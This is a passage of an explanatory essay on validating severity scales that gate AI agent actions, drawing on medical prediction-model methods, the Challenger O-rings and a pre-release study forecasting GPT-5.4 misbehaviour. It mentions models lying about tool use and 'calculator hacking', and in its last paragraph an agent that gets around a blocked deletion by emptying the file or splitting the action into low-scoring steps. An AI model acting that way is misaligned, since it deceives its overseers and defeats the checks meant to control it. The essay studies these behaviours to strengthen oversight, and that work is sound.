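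Probability becomes important again when the rule covers many actions. Suppose 10,000 actions a year could cause the $10 billion disaster, and blocking them all costs $10 million. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing it, the rule prevents $100 million of expected harm. If the chance is one in a billion, the rule prevents only $100,000, a hundredth of what it costs. Nobody can measure probabilities this small by counting outcomes, so a company that blocks on severity alone is making an unstated judgement about them.

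The shuttle's O-rings are a real example of an overly broad severity label. NASA had designated them "Criticality 1" since December 1982, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. This meant that they had no backup and their failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. The label was correct, but it applied equally to every launch, so it had a likelihood ratio of 1 and couldn't help NASA choose between launching on a warm morning and launching on a cold one.

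NASA could either ground the shuttle or make exceptions, and it kept making exceptions. Presenters at an August 1985 briefing to NASA headquarters described the seals as critical but concluded that it was safe to fly. A formal launch constraint had been in place since July, but later flights went ahead. In January 1986 the problem was listed as closed in the tracking system, which the responsible managers later called an error, so the constraint did not come up at Challenger's readiness review.

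Obeying the severity label would have grounded the shuttle and saved the Challenger crew. A minimum launch temperature of 65°F would also have stopped the Challenger launch, while stopping only four of the 24 earlier flights in the commission's comparison. It would not have removed the danger entirely, because three of the warmer flights also had damage.

People also stop paying attention to a gate that flags too much, as Claude Code's users seem to have done when they approved 97% of its permission prompts. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that in practice let the agent run almost any command without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may have rejected many of them because they disliked the approach rather than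 because they saw a danger, but the figure suggests that people will read a request when it seems to matter.

Severity alone is therefore a reasonable basis for blocking actions that are easy to recognise and rarely needed. OpenAI's automatic stop for models that reach the internet during training fits this description, because its training runs no longer use a live connection. A rule against deleting files would not, because agents delete files often, and nearly always safely.

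## How to test a severity scale before it gates AI decisions

A useful gate has to tell the few dangerous file deletions from the many safe ones, and a company can test whether its severity scale does this before the scale blocks anything. Medical researchers have written the most detailed guidance on such tests. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report when they build or evaluate a prediction model. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 18 questions for judging whether an evaluation is biased or irrelevant to the intended use.

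Most of this guidance also applies to AI gates. The invented company's file deletions can serve as the example of an agent action, and GPT-5.4 is a real example of a model release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often the model would misbehave and compared the forecasts with what it did.

### Fix the outcome and the information

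Before testing a severity scale, the company has to write down the harm it wants the scale to predict, such as "within 90 days, someone needs the deleted file and no other copy exists", because nobody can test whether a deletion "looks like a 4". Collins and colleagues ask for both the outcome and the time horizon. The horizon affects the results. With a seven-day limit, the test would count a deletion as harmless if the customer didn't notice it until the end of the month.

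The company then lists the information the gate will have when the agent issues the command: the user's request, the file's location, whether a backup exists and when someone last opened the file. It saves this information at that moment so that nothing learned later can enter the test. The review *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* used *PROBAST+AI* for a similar check, on whether a model's inputs are available when people would use the model.

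Williams and colleagues chose 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools, and forecast how many of GPT-5.4's replies in ChatGPT would show each kind between 7 and 21 days after release. To make the forecasts, they took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had GPT-5.4 write a new one.

The team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and replaced them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. It had not yet looked at the outcomes, so the new forecasts were still a fair test of the method. But a strict test of a gate would use the March forecasts, because the April ones came too late to inform the release.

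### Score without the outcome

Raters now score the deletions from the saved information alone. If a language model scores all of them, two people should separately score a few hundred, including many from the top severity levels, and the company should measure how well all three agree. Poor agreement is easy to fix at this stage by rewriting the criteria, and it makes little sense to go on until alpha reaches the 0.80 that Caban proposes for scores that gate deployment.

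People who didn't score the deletions should later decide which ones did harm, without seeing the scores. Otherwise a reviewer who sees a score of 5 may look harder for damage. Collins and colleagues ask researchers to report both kinds of blinding.

Williams and colleagues used a language model with fixed instructions to label both the simulated replies and the real ones. This makes the two rates comparable, but if that model misses a certain kind of lie in both sets, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are too low.

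The test cases must also be newer than the ones used to build the scale. The company wrote its criteria after studying last year's incidents, so it should test them on this year's deletions. Moons and colleagues warn that when information from development gets into the evaluation, which they call data leakage, the model usually looks better than it is.

### Run the scale silently

In a silent trial, a model scores real cases as they arrive, but the people making the decisions don't see the scores. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a Toronto children's hospital. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. It had an AUC of 0.90 on a held-out part of the original data. In the silent trial, from August to December 2020, the AUC was 0.50 and the model flagged every kidney.

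The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. After the researchers converted the new images, the AUC rose to 0.85. That figure comes from the cases they had used to find the fault, so a second silent trial on new patients, in which a retrained model reached 0.91, is better evidence. The surgeons never saw the predictions, so the scores couldn't influence who had surgery in the way that triage levels can influence who gets admitted.

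The company can do the same by logging each score while its existing safeguards stay in place. It can also move deleted files to a hidden holding area for 90 days, so that a bad deletion does no lasting damage but is still counted as a bad deletion in the test.

A silent trial is only useful if someone checks the outcomes. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) found 75 such studies. Nearly all reported measures such as AUC, but far fewer described comparing the model's outputs with what was true of the patients in the clinic. There were also no formal guidelines for running these trials.

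### Review a random sample of what the gate would allow

Suppose the agents delete 40,000 files during the trial and the scale rates 1,000 of the deletions 4 or above. Reviewers check those 1,000 and find that six destroyed the only copy of a file that someone needed. If they stop there, the scale's sensitivity appears to be 100%, or six out of six. Any harmful deletions it missed are among the other 39,000, which nobody has checked.

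Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking only the flagged cases makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. It also happens outside medicine. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* criticises two early studies of how well police officers could recognise people on drugs. The researchers ran laboratory tests only on people the officers had judged to be under the influence, so they could not find drug users the officers had missed.

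The company therefore has to review a random sample of the unflagged deletions, because complaints would reveal only the losses that somebody noticed and reported.

Even a random sample gives only a rough estimate when misses are rare. If two of the 39,000 unflagged deletions were harmful, a random sample of 2,000 would have about a 90% chance of including neither. If it included one, the scaled-up estimate would be about 20 misses instead of two. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives*, a simulation study, describes a similar problem in medical testing. In its heart disease example, only 97 of 6,745 people with a negative result had the definitive test.

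The company can run a simple automatic check on every unflagged deletion, such as whether anyone later searched for the file. It can also review more of the deletions that scored just below the cut-off, where misses are most likely, and weight the results so that a deletion with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* calls for the same kind of weighting in studies that deliberately include extra harmful cases.

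Williams and colleagues also looked for misbehaviour that none of their 20 categories covered. An automated audit of about 700,000 real replies found no new type, and they concluded that any such type probably occurred in fewer than one reply in 35,000. That estimate assumes that the audit would detect any type that appeared at least ten times, and the evidence for this is one earlier behaviour that it would have caught.

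### Set the threshold from the costs

The rule for catastrophes, to stop an action when its expected harm exceeds the cost of stopping, also works for ordinary actions. Dividing one cost by the other gives the threshold:

threshold probability = cost of stopping / cost of the harm.

If an interruption costs $5 and the harm would cost $50,000, the threshold is 0.01%. If the harm would cost $1,000, it is 0.5%.

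Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain how medical researchers use such a threshold to evaluate a test. Decision curve analysis counts each false alarm as a fraction of a catch, and the threshold, p, sets the fraction:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p).

It then compares the gate with two simple alternatives, stopping everything and stopping nothing. Suppose a full check of the holding area shows that the scale missed two harmful deletions, so there were eight in all. The table gives the results in dollars.

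| | Deletions stopped | Harmful ones stopped | Cost of stopping | Net saving if each harm costs $50,000 | Net saving if each harm costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop nothing | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Stop scores of 4 or above | 1,000 | 6 | $5,000 | $295,000 | $1,000 |
| Stop every deletion | 40,000 | 8 | $200,000 | $200,000 | −$192,000 |

The gate's positive predictive value is only 0.6%, meaning that 994 of every 1,000 alarms are false. It is still the best of the three options at either cost because 0.6% is above both thresholds, though at $1,000 its benefit barely exceeds its cost.

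The comparison depends on very few events. If a harmful deletion costs $50,000, the gate would do worse than stopping every deletion if it caught four of the eight harmful deletions instead of six. The company should recalculate the table for a range of costs and catch rates before relying on it.

The simple rule also assumes that stopping an action always prevents the harm. A gate that only asks a person for approval may not prevent it. The testers in Anthropic's study blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. With reviewers like that, the threshold for the $50,000 harm would rise from 0.01% to about 0.07%, because they would approve most dangerous commands anyway. Vickers and colleagues give a medical example in which, if a drug becomes half as effective, the risk of disease must be twice as high to justify the side effects.

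### How many trials a rare harm needs

If each action has probability p of causing harm, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent actions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* to the bedside gives the exact formula:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

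Showing that a harm happens less than once in 10,000 actions therefore takes about 30,000 actions without a case. Once in 10,000, or 0.01%, is the threshold for the $50,000 harm, so the company's 39,000 unflagged deletions would have been just enough if none had been harmful. Two were harmful, and although the estimated rate is 0.005%, the upper bound is about 0.016%, so the company can't yet be confident that the deletions it plans to allow are below the threshold.

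The actions also have to be independent. If an agent deletes files in batches of 100, and each batch is either all safe or all dangerous, 30,000 deletions amount to only 300 trials, and the upper bound is 1%.

A count of zero may reflect a poor search rather than an absence of harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no harm from a drug to consider how thoroughly they looked and for how long. Drug regulators also use the 3/n rule for side effects that never appeared in trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they advise against estimating frequencies from reports that doctors and patients choose to send in. AI incident logs have the same weakness because they also depend on what people choose to report.

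Model releases offer far fewer comparable trials. If a developer had released 20 models without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the risk of one would still be about 14% per release, even assuming all 20 models were equally dangerous. Each release produces millions of replies, so a developer can measure common misbehaviour well, but it needs other evidence to estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

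### Substitutes for outcomes that are too rare to count

Near misses are more common than losses. For the company, a near miss might be a case where the only copy of some data is deleted but someone notices in time to undo it. *AI as an intervention* suggests that silent trials measure a more immediate outcome that correlates with the one that matters, but the company would have to show that this correlation exists. It could check whether products with more near misses per 1,000 deletions later lost more data per 1,000 deletions. The correlation might not hold, because a near miss is a case in which some safeguard worked. The worst losses may come from systems that have no such safeguard and so record few near misses.

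Simulation can produce many more trials. Williams and colleagues compared forecasts across three model releases for types of prohibited content, such as hate speech, whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, while an older test built from prompts that had caused problems before did so in seven. But for GPT-5.4, simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

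The simulation's accuracy varied widely between behaviours. Lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 cases per 100,000 replies, and the simulation had predicted 198. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. If OpenAI had set a limit of 10 for this behaviour, the model would have passed based on the simulation's forecast, but it would have failed if the previous model's rate of 11 had been used as the forecast.

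A developer can validate a simulation by running it on a model already in use and comparing the results with that model's real record. Williams and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4 and found that most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even an accurate simulation would predict only how often a model lies about tools, not how much damage the lies do.

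Simulation also has trouble measuring rare behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to extrapolate past this limit. A model that refuses a dangerous request nearly every time still has a small probability of answering it. The researchers estimated this probability for each request in a small test set, fitted a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale, and extended the line to predict the highest value in a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

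That is useful for deciding what to investigate, but a tenfold error in either direction could easily move a model across a threshold. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test requests come from the same distribution as real ones, but people who want to misuse a model will look for requests the testers didn't think of. To validate such a forecast, a developer should compare it with a later period of real use, not only with a larger set of requests from the same source.

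Expert forecasts may be the only evidence available about a disaster with no precedent. A company can test its experts on more common events, for example by asking them for the chance that each of 200 software changes will lose data within 90 days. Good calibration on those events is only weak evidence that the experts' one-in-a-million estimates are accurate. It is safer to treat such estimates as a range and check whether the decision changes across it. If stopping is worthwhile at both one in 10,000 and one in 10 million, the company doesn't need a more precise estimate to decide.

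### Test again when conditions change

Collins and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model", because a test covers only the conditions it was run in. A new AI model can behave differently with much the same users, as the threefold rise in lying about tools shows. A new tool might let the company's agents delete files from a cloud drive that has no holding area. New users might give vaguer instructions. Any of these changes is a reason to run the silent trial again.

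Changes can go unannounced, so the company should also repeat the test on a schedule. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although updates to the model's instructions may explain part of this. Rescoring a fixed set of old deletions quickly shows whether the grader has changed, but checking whether a score of 4 still means the same chance of harm requires new deletions with known outcomes.

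Retesting is harder once the gate is live, because the company can't observe what a blocked deletion would have done. It could let through a small random share of the flagged deletions that the holding area makes fully recoverable, and record what happens. It could not safely do the same with actions that might leak passwords, because a leak can't be undone. Medicine offers less guidance on retesting than on the first test. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI tools in healthcare, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire these tools in routine practice.

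Medical guidance also treats each patient as a separate case, and a patient's condition doesn't adapt to get past a score. But an AI agent that is blocked from deleting a file may overwrite it with an empty one, or reach the same result through several steps that each score low enough to pass. A test for an AI gate should therefore record the harm done by whole sessions as well as single actions, and include deliberate attempts to get around the gate.
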